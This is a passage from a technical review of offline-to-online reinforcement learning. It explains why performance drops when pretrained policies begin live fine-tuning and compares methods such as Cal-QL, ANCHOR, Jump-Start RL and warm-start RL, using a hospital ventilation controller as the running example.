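The remedy in *Cal-QL* is to stop pushing once the estimate is low enough. A critic is *calibrated* with respect to a reference policy $\mu$ if, in every recorded state,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big]\;\ge\;V^\mu(s),$$

where $V^\mu(s)$ is the expected return of $\mu$ from that state. Nakamoto and colleagues use the behaviour policy as the reference, because its value is easy to get. They add up the rewards that followed each state in the recorded episode, which requires no guess about actions outside the log. The bracket in the CQL objective then becomes

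$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q_\theta(s,a),\,V^\mu(s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big].$$

When the estimate is above $V^\mu(s)$, the penalty works as before. When the estimate is below $V^\mu(s)$, the maximum equals $V^\mu(s)$, which doesn't depend on the critic's weights, so the penalty no longer pushes the estimate down. The change takes one line of code.

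If the behaviour policy is worth 6 in the example above, the estimate for the pretrained action stays at about 6 instead of falling to 2. The policy would no longer switch to the explored action worth 5, but it would still switch to one worth 7, and the return would fall from 10 to 7. The floor should therefore keep the policy from falling much below the behaviour policy, though it doesn't prevent a drop. In the hospital, that is the old controller's level, which is a sensible floor. The floor is not strictly guaranteed with a neural network, and Nakamoto and colleagues claim only that it holds on average over the recorded states.

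The experiments tested Cal-QL on 11 simulated tasks: four mazes for a four-legged robot, three kitchen tasks, three tasks for a robot hand, and the pick-and-place task. Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 to 90 out of 100 during the online phase. CQL rose from 42 to 71, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), another offline method, rose from 50 to 69. Cal-QL had the best final score on 9 of the 11 tasks, counting one tie with CQL. It also had the lowest average regret, 0.22 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, compared with 0.38 for IQL and 0.41 for CQL. The largest gap was on the robot hand's pen-turning task, where CQL fell from 55 to 13 and did not recover during the experiment, while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99.

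A second experiment gives stronger evidence than better scores alone that low estimates caused the drop, because it changes only the log. In one of the mazes, Nakamoto and colleagues replaced a diverse log with a narrow one, in which a scripted controller always walked from the same start to the same goal. With the narrow log, CQL's estimates were far too low. When live learning began, they rose sharply, and performance fell at the same moment and did not recover. Cal-QL's performance did not drop. With the diverse log, CQL's estimates were already above Cal-QL's floor, so the floor was almost never active and the two methods performed similarly.

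The log of a single well-tuned hospital controller would also be narrow, so a hospital that trained with plain CQL could expect the more severe form of this problem.

### Estimates that are too high

Wang and colleagues suspect the opposite error, and in a different place: the states missing from the log, which conservative training leaves alone.

Their toy example with the ventilation unit can be reduced to a single update. Suppose the pretrained action is worth 10 and the critic correctly estimates it at 10. While exploring, the policy takes an action that is really worth 5 and arrives in an unrecorded state, which the critic still values at 20 because of its initial settings. With no immediate reward and $\gamma=0.99$, the target for the exploratory action is $0.99\times20=19.8$. That action now looks almost twice as good as the pretrained one, so the policy switches to it. The policy's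 return then stays at 5 until repeated visits to the unrecorded state lower the estimate of 20.

A floor at 6 would not help, because the estimate for the pretrained action was never too low.

To look for overestimates in practice, Wang and colleagues pretrained policies with InAC, an offline method that keeps actions absent from the log out of both the policy and the training targets. They then trained the policies live with SAC for 10,000 steps, after which performance had generally fallen. For 1,000 states from the log, they used the original offline critic to score the actions that the new policy would choose. SAC had moved the policy towards actions that this critic rated above the pretrained policy's choices. InAC had avoided these actions during pretraining, despite their high scores, because they were not in the log, and it mostly continued to avoid them when it was used for live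 training. This is good evidence that overestimates draw the policy away from its pretrained behaviour. However, the test covers unfamiliar actions in familiar states, so it supports the toy example's mechanism only indirectly.

They also tested whether existing safeguards prevent the drop. Starting from near-optimal policies, they ran three protective methods 15 times each in two environments. The first method kept a frozen copy of the pretrained policy and chose between its actions and those of a second policy that was still learning. The second used a behaviour constraint that penalised distance from earlier versions of the policy. The third trained ten critics with CQL and switched to SAC for the online phase. With each method, performance dropped in at least one environment, and none fully prevented severe drops.

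Continuing to use the offline method during the online phase worked better. InAC, IQL and a third offline method, AWAC, largely avoided the drop, though IQL was the least reliable of the three. They also learned slowly, and in a couple of environments SAC ended far ahead of all of them after its initial collapse. This is partly because they explore less. When Wang and colleagues reduced the randomness in InAC's live actions, its performance dropped slightly less but also improved much less by the end. They propose Automatic Jump-Start, which gives a learning policy control of a growing part of each episode.

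These experiments measure the drop as the worst fall in return, expressed as a fraction of the initial return. This measure suits policies that start out good but is less informative about poor ones, because a policy that falls from 0.01 to 0 scores −1, the same as one that falls from 0.9 to 0.

### Whether both accounts can hold

The two accounts are compatible because a policy abandons a good action whenever a worse one has a higher estimated value, whether the good action's estimate is too low or the worse one's is too high. Which error dominates probably depends on how the critic was trained. CQL pushes down the values of unfamiliar actions and can lower the values of good ones too. Because InAC keeps unfamiliar actions out of its training, it doesn't adjust their values, and some will be too high by chance. Nakamoto and colleagues based their diagnosis on critics of the first type, and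 Wang and colleagues ran their scoring test on critics of the second.

Some of each paper's results fit the other paper's explanation. Wang and colleagues trained several critics at once and used the lowest of their estimates, which should prevent overestimation. With ten critics, the estimates became far too low in two of the three environments, and performance there dropped quickly and had not returned to its initial level after 700,000 steps. With two critics, learning was faster and the final policy was better, but there was still a severe early drop. In the third environment, more critics helped. Using the median estimate instead of the lowest avoided extreme values and sped up learning, but it did not reduce the drop. Fine-tuning generally went better when the critics' estimates were closer to the returns that the pretrained policies actually earned, and both overestimates and underestimates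 hurt it.

*Cal-QL* includes a method that trains with CQL offline and removes the conservative penalty for the online phase. Its average score fell from 42 to 29, and its score on one kitchen task fell from 71 to 0. Removing the penalty lets low estimates rise faster, so it should have helped if low estimates were the whole problem. The penalty must have been protecting the policy, probably from overestimated actions.

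The theory in *Cal-QL* also has room for both errors. It splits the regret over $K$ live episodes into two sums:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[V^\star(s_0)-\max_a Q^k_\theta(s_0,a)\big]+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q^k_\theta(s_0,a)-V^{\pi^k}(s_0)\big].$$

$V^\star$ is the value of the best policy, $V^{\pi^k}$ is the value of the policy used in episode $k$, and $s_0$ is the starting state. The first sum is large when the critic's estimates are too low, and the second is large when they are too high. If the best policy has a value of 12, the current policy has a value of 5, and the critic's highest estimate is 6, that episode's regret of 7 splits into 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 − 5 = 1. If the highest estimate is 20, the same regret splits into 12 − 20 = −8 and 20 − 5 = 15. A method therefore needs some calibration to limit the first sum and some conservatism to limit the second.

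For an idealised version of Cal-QL, Nakamoto and colleagues turn this into a bound that holds with high probability:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\tilde O\Big(\min\Big\{C^\mu_{\pi^\star}H\sqrt{dK\log|\mathcal F|},\;\;K\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\star-V^\mu\big]+H\sqrt{d_\mu K\log|\mathcal F|}\Big\}\Big).$$

$\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, $H$ is the number of decisions per episode, and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of critics the method could choose from. The complexity of the learning problem is $d$ in general and $d_\mu$ when only calibrated critics are considered, and $d_\mu$ is never larger than $d$. $C^\mu_{\pi^\star}$ is large when the log covers the best policy poorly.

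The second entry in the minimum matters when the behaviour policy is already good. If that policy falls short of the best policy by 0.1 per episode, the shortfall adds 10 to the second entry after 100 episodes and 1,000 after 10,000. The square-root terms grow only tenfold between those points, so the first entry becomes smaller in a long run. The first entry has the same form as the bound for *Hybrid RL*, which uses the log without conservatism or calibration, but with an equal or smaller coverage constant.

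Some of the drop may not come from inaccurate value estimates. Wang and colleagues blended near-optimal pretrained policies with the final policies that SAC had learned from them. A 70–30 blend performed at a near-random level, even though both policies were good. A learner that moved in a straight line from one to the other would pass through this poor blend even with a perfect critic. This suggests that accurate estimates alone may not be enough to prevent a drop. It doesn't show that a drop is unavoidable, because real learning doesn't follow a straight line, and Wang and colleagues consider the drops they measured much larger than necessary.

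### Predicting which remedy will work

An engineer with a pretrained policy may not know which error its critic has. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for online training that doesn't require this knowledge. The engineer compares the pretrained policy's return with the average return of the logged episodes. If the policy's return is higher, online training should protect the policy. If the log's average is higher, online training should keep using the log. If they are about equal, either approach should work.

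The logged behaviour can be much better than the policy trained on it. In a task where a robot hand has to move a ball, every episode in the log succeeds, yet policies trained on it with Cal-QL succeeded about 1 per cent of the time. Protecting such a policy is pointless, but the log still contains complete solutions.

Li and colleagues tested the rule on 21 combinations of task and log, each with three ways of pretraining: Cal-QL, another conservative method called ReBRAC, and plain imitation of the log. That gave 63 cases, with 10 runs each. To protect the policy, they either collected 5,000 steps of live data before the first update or kept the offline method's conservatism. To keep learning from the log, they drew half of every training batch from it, with or without resetting the network to random weights first. In each case, they compared the better method for protecting the policy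 with the better method for using the log after 500,000 live steps.

The rule was right in 45 of the 63 cases, or 71 per cent. It was right in 24 of 32 cases where the policy was better and 19 of 23 where the log was better, but in only 2 of 8 where they were about equal. The opposite kind of method was the clear winner in just three cases. Always choosing to protect the policy would have been right in 27 cases, or 43 per cent. The result depends somewhat on the margin within which the policy and the log count as about equal. Li and colleagues used 0.05, on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance. The rule is right in 46 cases with no margin and in 37 with a margin of 0.1.

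Applying the rule requires first measuring the pretrained policy's return in live trials. Using the critic's estimates instead cut the hit rate to 51 per cent and raised the share of opposite results from 5 to 30 per cent. This is consistent with pretrained critics often being badly wrong.

The rule predicts which method ends up best, which may not be the one that avoids an early drop. Li and colleagues measured the largest drop below, and the largest gain above, the better of the two starting points, the pretrained policy or the log. The table gives their averages for the 32 cases in which the pretrained policy was better than the log.

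| Online phase | Deepest fall in 50,000 steps | Deepest fall in 500,000 steps | Largest gain in 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard online algorithm, live data only | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| The same, after collecting 5,000 live steps | 0.33 | 0.39 | **0.47** |
| Offline conservatism kept, live data only | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Half of each batch from the log | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Half from the log, network reset | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
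| Offline conservatism kept, half from the log | **0.07** | **0.12** | 0.27 |

Collecting live data first gives the largest gain but barely reduces the fall. Combining conservatism with the log reduces the early fall by four-fifths but gives up more than a third of the gain that standard training achieves. The cases vary widely around these averages, but the pattern agrees with Wang and colleagues' findings for InAC. A researcher who only wants the best final policy would choose the method in the second row, while a hospital would probably choose the one in the last row.

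When the log is better than the policy, these measures give a large "fall" for every method, which mostly reflects poor pretraining. For example, if the log averages 1 and the policy starts at 0.01, the policy is already 0.99 below the reference point before live learning begins.

The same experiments contain some evidence for forgetting. In two illustrative cases with Cal-QL pretraining, Li and colleagues tracked the critic's error on the log during the online phase. Where the log was better than the policy and training used only live data, the error passed 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps and the value estimates diverged. Where the policy was better, the error peaked near 100 and the estimates didn't diverge. Training on batches split evenly between logged and live data kept the critic stable. Calibration at the end of offline training therefore doesn't ensure that the estimates remain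 accurate once training stops using the log.

### Updating only when the critics agree

*OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method, changes how the policy uses the critic rather than how the critic learns. It fine-tunes generative control policies, which produce a robot's movement by refining random noise over several steps. Its offline stage trains the policy to imitate human demonstrations and produces no critic. Live learning then uses several critics at once.

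For each state, the method generates a group of possible actions. The *advantage* $A_{j,m}$ of action $j$ according to critic $m$ is that critic's estimate for the action minus its average estimate for the group. The policy becomes more likely to take actions with a positive advantage and less likely to take those with a negative one. In the conservative version, the advantage that drives the update is

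$$\hat A_j=\begin{cases}\min_m A_{j,m} & \text{if all critics give a positive advantage,}\\ \max_m A_{j,m} & \text{if all give a negative one,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If three critics estimate an action's advantage as 3, 1 and 2, the policy moves towards that action with a weight of 1. If they estimate −4, −1 and −2, it moves away with a weight of −1. If they estimate 6, 1 and −1, the policy's preference for the action doesn't change, although the average is 2. CQL guards only against high estimates, whereas this rule shrinks both positive and negative estimates towards zero when the critics disagree.

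Patil and colleagues guarded against both overestimates and underestimates because the critics' estimates swung between the two without the conservative rule. They compared the estimates with the returns that the robot actually earned at early, middle and late stages of training, and found that the rule made the estimates settle close to the true returns. Working with advantages also removes any error that is the same for all actions. For example, if a critic's estimates are all 8 too low, it values actions worth 10 and 5 at 2 and −3, but the difference is still 5.

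The rule can't detect a mistake that all the critics share. In the earlier example, live data corrected the estimate for the action worth 5 before the estimate for the action worth 10. If every critic had learned from the same trials, all of them might have assigned the wrong action a higher value.

Learning curves on simulated manipulation tasks show that the conservative rule largely removed the drop in performance between imitation and live learning. Without it, success rates oscillated on a task that required hanging a tool precisely, and levelled off on a longer two-armed task. The rule made more difference when the critics used camera images. In that setting, imitating the robot's own successful episodes was not enough to make training converge. Patil and colleagues also pretrained the critic with Cal-QL and added a warm start, which means collecting live data before training. This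 helped their basic method slightly but did not stop it from collapsing.

These results do not show that the rule would work for a near-optimal policy. Patil and colleagues stopped the imitation phase at a success rate of 50 per cent or less, so their policies' performance had less room to fall than that of the near-optimal policies whose collapse Wang and colleagues recorded. The policies also differ in kind from those in the *Cal-QL* tests, which could explain why calibration helped so much less.

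### Lost return and harm

These experiments all measure a loss of return or success, and none measures damage. For most tasks in *Cal-QL*, the score is the proportion of attempts that reach the goal. An attempt would therefore count as a success if a robot arm knocked the distracting object to the floor and then placed the right one in the bin. A walking robot that stood still in the maze would score zero, even though it damaged nothing.

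Improving the return can make behaviour rougher. In one of Patil and colleagues' tests, a policy had to push a T-shaped block into position, with a penalty of 1 for every step until it finished. The policy learned to make larger movements that finished the task sooner, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers added a penalty for the size of each movement, it learned to make smaller ones. The first policy is no worse than the second by the drop measure, but its larger movements could cause harder collisions on a real robot.

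Cal-QL's floor has the same limit because it is based on the behaviour policy's reward, so it does not protect against costs that the reward omits. A conservative cost critic addresses these costs, but if it overestimates the danger too much, the policy can become too cautious to learn.

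## Simulation experiments on loosening the tie to the original policy

A policy that stays as conservative online as it was in offline training avoids most of the early drop in performance but improves slowly. Researchers have therefore tried keeping the policy close to its offline data, or to its pretrained behaviour, at the start of online learning and loosening that tie later. The methods differ in what they tie the policy to and in what controls the loosening.

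### Loosening on a timetable

One simple version builds on TD3-BC, an offline method that Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu introduced in 2021. Its policy picks one definite action $\pi(s)$ in each state, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\alpha\,(\pi(s)-a)^2\,\big].$$

The first term favours actions for which the critic estimates a high value. The second, a behaviour constraint, penalises distance from the recorded action $a$. The imitation weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The method divides the critic's estimates by their average size, so a given $\alpha$ has a similar effect in tasks with large and small rewards.

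Beeson and Montana (2022), in *Improving TD3-BC*, lower the weight gradually during the online phase. After each of $N$ updates they multiply it by

$$\kappa=\exp\!\Big[\frac1N\log\frac{\alpha_{\text{end}}}{\alpha_{\text{start}}}\Big].$$

The weight falls from 0.4 to 0.1 over 100 updates if $\kappa$ is about 0.986, and it is 0.2 halfway through. Suppose the old hospital controller held a valve half open, and the critic's estimate rises steadily by 0.08 as the valve goes from fully closed to fully open. The objective is then highest at 60 per cent open when the weight is 0.4, at 70 per cent when it is 0.2 and at 90 per cent when it is 0.1. Each halving of the weight doubles how far the policy moves from the recorded action.

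Beeson and Montana first tried loosening the tie before any live learning. After a million steps of offline training, they stopped updating the critic, cut the tie's weight to a fifth of its value and trained only the policy for another 250,000 steps. With a mediocre log for a simulated hopping robot, the score rose from 57 to 100, which is expert level. The cut didn't suit every log, and they left the weight unchanged for three of the twelve.

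For the online phase, Beeson and Montana used one schedule throughout, from 0.4 to 0.2 over 245,000 live steps. Scores rose on ten of the twelve logs and stayed about the same on the other two, where the pretrained policy was already at expert level. There were few severe drops, but one policy took almost the whole period to settle. They acknowledge that the remaining drops may be unacceptable in high-risk settings.

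In their online phase, the recorded action $a$ comes from newly collected data, not from the original log. The penalty therefore slows changes to the policy but doesn't keep it close to the actions in the original log. If the hospital's policy drifts towards colder wards, the newest data will contain the settings that made them cold, and the penalty will start to keep the policy near those settings.

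### Loosening in response to returns or individual examples

A timetable loosens the tie even while performance is falling. In 2022, Yi Zhao and colleagues proposed adjusting the imitation weight according to the returns measured during live learning instead. Beeson and Montana describe learning with this method as reasonably stable but note that it needs several critics and some domain knowledge. Measured returns also arrive late and vary by chance. If one mild week raises the hospital's savings, the method could loosen the tie for a reason unrelated to the policy.

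Recent methods set the tie separately for each training example. *From Static Constraints to Dynamic Adaptation* (2026) presents DARE, which uses a model of past behaviour to sort examples. Those that resemble past behaviour keep the cautious training rule, and the others get a more flexible one, whether they came from the log or from live learning. In the hospital, an ordinary live morning could get the cautious rule, and a technician's unusual override in the log could get the flexible one. On standard simulated tasks, DARE made fine-tuning more stable and reached better final performance than the methods it was compared with.

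Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *State Proficiency-Based Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, switch the imitation penalty on and off according to how well the policy seems to be doing in each state. Their method, SPA, compares the critic's estimate for the current policy's action with its estimate for a reference policy's action. The reference is the pretrained policy for logged examples and the best policy so far for live ones. If the reference action scores 10, SPA keeps the penalty when the current action scores 11 and removes it when the current action scores 8, so that the policy can look for a better action. SPA also removes the penalty if the current action scores below the average for that state.

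With a log of mediocre behaviour, SPA raised the hopping robot's score from 60 to 111, the highest of the six fine-tuning methods compared. With a log of random behaviour, a simulated walking robot's score fell from 4 to almost zero. SPA uses the critic to decide where to remove the penalty, so if the critic underestimates a good action, SPA removes the penalty in a state where the policy was already doing well. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) also varies the constraint by state, but applies it selectively to high-quality actions so that the policy isn't held to poor ones.

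### A temporary anchor to the pretrained policy

In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) tie the policy to a fixed copy of the pretrained policy. They study live learning without access to the log, where early drops in performance can be severe. In their tests with CQL, training on live data alone often caused a sharp fall in performance, while keeping the full conservative penalty often reduced final performance. Changing learning rates, network sizes or the number of updates per live step did not reliably prevent the fall. Penalising changes in the critic slowed those changes, but the policy still collapsed, so they restrained the policy directly.

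The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_t(s,a)\big]-\beta_t\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{off}}(\cdot|s)\big)\big],\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0\max\Big(1-\frac{t}{T_{\mathrm{KL}}},\,0\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the pretrained policy and both averages are over states met during live learning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. Its weight falls in a straight line from $\beta_0$ to zero over the first $T_{\mathrm{KL}}$ live steps. In a single state, the ideal solution is

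$$\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{off}}(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(Q_t(s,a)/\beta_t\big).$$

Suppose the pretrained policy uses the usual ventilation setting 95 per cent of the time and an alternative 5 per cent, and the critic rates the alternative 1 point higher. The new policy uses the alternative 13 per cent of the time with $\beta=1$, 28 per cent with $\beta=0.5$ and 89 per cent with $\beta=0.2$. Although $\beta$ falls steadily, most of the change in behaviour comes as it drops from 0.5 to 0.2. If the critic is wrong about the alternative, the occasional early trials can correct its estimate before the policy comes to depend on that estimate.

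ANCHOR also allows a small conservative penalty on the critic. Cho and colleagues used it in the two kitchen tasks and set it to zero in the other four.

The tests covered six simulated tasks. Two used a four-legged robot in the same maze and differed only in the log used for offline training. The others were two kitchen tasks for a robot arm and two tasks for a robot hand, opening a door and turning a pen. Each task had five runs of 400,000 live steps. ANCHOR's average success rate started at 0.46, fell by as much as 0.12 in the first 100,000 steps, and ended at 0.96. Cal-QL's started at 0.44, fell by as much as 0.35 over the same period, and ended at 0.69. Cal-QL ran without the log during the live steps, unlike in Nakamoto and colleagues' main experiments, so this isn't a fair test of its original design.

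On three of the tasks, Cho and colleagues compared ANCHOR, which gradually removes the anchor, with a version that kept the anchor at its initial weight throughout and one that had no anchor. Without an anchor, performance on all three tasks collapsed early. The permanent anchor reduced the collapse but limited later improvement, especially where the pretrained policy was not already strong. Gradual removal most consistently combined early stability with final success.

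A related experiment replaced the anchor with a penalty for departing from the logged actions, and it shows the effect of the tie's strength separately from the effect of removing the tie.

| Tie to the original behaviour | Kitchen: early fall | Kitchen: final success | Pen: early fall | Pen: final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak imitation, permanent | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Weak imitation, gradually removed | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
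| Strong imitation, permanent | 0.22 | 0.57 | **0.07** | 0.93 |
| Strong imitation, gradually removed | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| ANCHOR | **0.06** | **1.00** | 0.14 | **1.00** |

A weak imitation penalty hardly protected the policy, whether or not the penalty was removed. A strong penalty did, but in the kitchen the policy reached a high final success rate only when the penalty was removed. But in a maze, the strong, gradually removed penalty led to a larger drop in success and a lower final success rate than the weak one. The imitation runs used the log during live learning and a different schedule for the critic's conservatism, so comparing them with the ANCHOR runs doesn't isolate the difference between imitation and ANCHOR's penalty.

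Cho and colleagues also adapted PROTO, a 2023 method that ties the policy to a slowly changing copy of itself, and gave it the same starting weight and timetable as ANCHOR. On the pen task, PROTO's success rate fell by 0.46 and ANCHOR's by 0.14. In the maze, PROTO's fell by 0.07 and ANCHOR's by 0.11. ANCHOR's fixed reference therefore helped greatly on the pen task but not in the maze, though the two methods may also have differed in other settings.

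Measuring only the first 100,000 steps may make ANCHOR look better than it is in the kitchen tasks, where the anchor lasted 160,000 steps. In one of them, ANCHOR's deepest fall was 0.03 in the first 100,000 steps but 0.22 over the whole run. In the other, the figures were 0.06 and 0.15. The other methods' falls were almost the same in both periods. Some of the loss that the anchor prevents early may therefore occur later, as the anchor loosens or after it is gone. ANCHOR's average fall over the full run was still the smallest of the methods compared, at 0.17.

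An anchor can preserve only what the pretrained policy already does well. Cho and colleagues trained on the pen task and a kitchen task, starting from pretrained policies of different quality. With strong policies, performance dropped much less early in training with ANCHOR than without an anchor. With weak ones, the difference was small because there was little success to lose, and ANCHOR's final performance was at least comparable to that of training without an anchor.

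The anchor was not enough in harder tests. When the pretrained policy almost never succeeded at moving an object with the robot hand, every method stayed near zero. In a larger maze, ANCHOR ended below its starting level even though the anchor lasted for the whole run, and only Cal-QL improved meaningfully. ANCHOR adds no way to find rewards that the pretrained policy rarely reaches.

The theory in *ANCHOR* gives a reason for loosening the tie sooner when the policy is weak. If the anchor lasts $T_1$ steps and the remaining $T_2$ steps have none, total regret is at most

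$$T_1\Delta_{\text{off}}+C\sum_{t=1}^{T_1}\sqrt{\delta_t}+\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{base}}(T_2).$$

$\Delta_{\text{off}}$ is the gap between the pretrained policy and the best one, $\delta_t$ limits how far the policy may move from its anchor, and $C$ depends on the problem. The last term is the regret of ordinary learning once the anchor is gone. In a hospital, for example, 60 anchored days would add 300 kilowatt-hours to the first term if the pretrained policy saved 5 kilowatt-hours a day less than the best policy, and 3,000 if it saved 50 less.

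This bound does not show that the release is safe, because its last term includes any drop after the anchor ends. It also assumes that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in the states that follow, which is false if a rare action freezes a coil on one cold night. Cho and colleagues offer the theory as an interpretation of how anchoring helps, not as a guarantee that learning will converge.

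### Handing over control

Another approach keeps the old policy unchanged and gives a second policy a growing share of the decisions. In policy expansion, which Haichao Zhang, Wei Xu and Haonan Yu proposed in 2023, both policies suggest an action at every step. The method then picks one at random, favouring the action with the higher estimated value.

The frozen copy helps only if the critic ranks the two actions correctly. In the version Cho and colleagues tested, each action's chance of selection is proportional to $\exp(10Q)$. If the critic rates the old policy's action at 0.5 and the new one's at 0.6, the agent picks the new action 73 per cent of the time. If the critic wrongly rates the new action at 0.9, the agent picks it 98 per cent of the time. This may explain why policy expansion still suffered early drops in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

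Jump-Start RL, a 2023 method by Ikechukwu Uchendu and colleagues, divides each episode by time instead. The old policy acts first, and the learning policy takes over for the remaining steps. At the start of the online phase, the learning policy controls only the last step. The handover then moves earlier when returns are high enough. The idea is that a mistake near the end of an episode has little time to do damage, while an early one can leave the system in an unfamiliar state for the rest of it.

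StepMix divides control similarly but moves the handover only as far as a pessimistic estimate allows, which gives it a proven guarantee in small problems. Jump-Start RL compares the average of the most recent returns with the best average so far, and a tolerance determines how readily the handover moves. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, near-optimal pretrained policies needed a small tolerance and mediocre ones needed a larger one. Too large a tolerance can give the learner control before it is ready, while too small a tolerance can leave a poor policy in control.

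Automatic Jump-Start, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, removes the tolerance. It trains a separate critic to estimate the return from following the old policy up to the handover and the second policy after it. This critic learns first from the log, then from live data after each episode. It uses more of the available data than an average of five recent returns, which is heavily affected by chance. The old policy also keeps learning, using the cautious offline method InAC, while the second policy learns with SAC.

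Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots with three logs each, using 15 runs for each pairing of robot and log and no tuning of settings. The average drop in performance was only slightly larger than InAC's, and the final improvement was greater. The final improvement was similar to SAC's, with a much smaller drop. Versions of Jump-Start RL with the tolerance set to zero had slightly smaller drops but improved much less.

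The handover also adapted to the quality of the pretrained policy. In a simulated running task with episodes of 1,000 steps, the learner took over quickly from a mediocre policy. When the pretrained policy was near-optimal, the learner's share of each episode settled at fewer than 100 steps.

Letting the learning policy control only the last steps at first gives less protection in a hospital, because a hospital does not reset after each episode. Even if the learning policy controls only the last hour of the day, it can freeze a coil or leave the wards cold the next morning.

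### Collecting data before learning

Warm-start RL also begins by running the old policy, but only to collect data. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) run the frozen pretrained policy for 5,000 live steps before the first update. They then discard the offline data and train with a standard online algorithm, with no behaviour constraint or conservative penalty. A hospital making 96 decisions a day would take 52 days to collect the first 5,000 steps.

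The first batch is meant to give the critic live examples of what the pretrained policy does. Zhou and colleagues found that, without the log, the critic's pessimistic estimates for unfamiliar actions entered the training targets for new data and lowered its estimates for that data too. By the time the critic recovered, the policy had often lost its pretrained skill. The first batch largely prevented this downward spiral. Without it, performance was worse or varied much more between runs in the three environments they tested.

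Performance still drops at first with warm-start RL. Zhou and colleagues consider a temporary fall unavoidable in some environments, and aim to prevent a loss from which the policy can hardly recover. On seven tasks, their method recovered quickly from its drop and performed better overall than the alternatives, many of which never recovered without the logged data.

Warm-start RL also recovered in newer tests by Cho and colleagues, but the drop beforehand could be large. Its average success fell by 0.37 in the first 100,000 steps and ended at 0.84, the second-highest final average. In one kitchen task, its success fell from 0.73 to about 0.05 and then rose to 0.93.

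ANCHOR and the methods that Cho and colleagues compared it with also began with 5,000 steps from the frozen policy, so this collection period cannot explain ANCHOR's smaller drop. The period is still useful to a cautious operator because the policy doesn't change during it, and the returns show how well that policy performs before anyone decides how closely training should keep to it.

### Choosing a schedule without testing it live

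Each method needs some settings before live learning begins, and the best values often depend on facts that only live trials reveal.

| Method | What changes the tie or the share of control | What engineers have to supply in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Decaying imitation weight | Number of updates | Starting weight, final weight and length of decay |
| Return-based imitation weight | Measured returns | Domain knowledge about the task |
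| SPA | Estimated value of the policy's action in each state | Strength of the penalty and a reasonably accurate critic |
| ANCHOR | Number of live steps | Starting weight, length of anchoring and strength of remaining conservatism |
| Policy expansion | Estimated value of each proposed action | How strongly the estimates affect the choice |
| Jump-Start RL | Average of recent returns | A tolerance suited to the pretrained policy |
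| Automatic Jump-Start | Estimated return of the two policies together | A log good enough for that estimate |
| Warm-start RL | End of the initial collection period | Length of that period |

Cho and colleagues chose the best of 18 combinations of settings for each task. In a hospital, one run of 400,000 steps would take more than 11 years, so trying all 18 combinations in turn would take about 200 years. Shorter trials would still be risky, because any badly chosen schedule could cause the drop that the method is meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to tuning Jump-Start RL on the live system. That would mean testing settings on a hospital's heating while patients and doctors are in the building.

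Some evidence suggests that schedules don't need precise tuning. Beeson and Montana used the same online schedule for all twelve logs. On three tasks, ANCHOR still had smaller drops than training without an anchor when its starting weight and duration were changed moderately. Cho and colleagues also applied a variant to four more tasks with one fixed schedule, but it had mixed effects on stability.

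Engineers can also set the strength of the constraint during offline training. In *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jing and colleagues adjust it automatically. They used a single configuration for 39 datasets and improved on their baseline by an average of 35 per cent. Their method removes one source of tuning but doesn't determine when to loosen the constraint once the policy is live.

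Cho and colleagues did not test ANCHOR under hard safety limits, but keeping a policy close to the old one can give some protection against harms that the reward leaves out. If the old controller always kept warm water moving through the coils in freezing weather, a policy held close to it will probably do so too, even if the reward counts only energy. As the tie loosens, that protection weakens, and the policy may learn to shut off the water to save energy unless training includes a separate estimate of the danger.

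## Simulation experiments on pessimistic estimates of danger

If a cost critic deliberately overestimates the danger of unfamiliar actions, the policy should avoid them. In practice, safe policies trained offline often turn out either unsafe or overly conservative. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes both problems to biased value estimates caused by gaps in the recorded data. The outcome also depends on how the policy is trained to choose actions from these estimates.

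### Rejecting actions that look dangerous

Conservative Safety Critics, the method that Bharadhwaj and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains its critic $Q_C$ to overestimate the probability of failure by minimising

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'\sim D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-(c+\gamma\,\bar Q_C(s',a'))\big)^2\Big],$$

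where $c$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The bracket is the one from conservative Q-learning with its sign reversed, so training can reduce the loss by raising the estimated danger of the actions that the policy prefers. The store of experience $D$ fills up during live learning, and engineers can put logged data into it beforehand.

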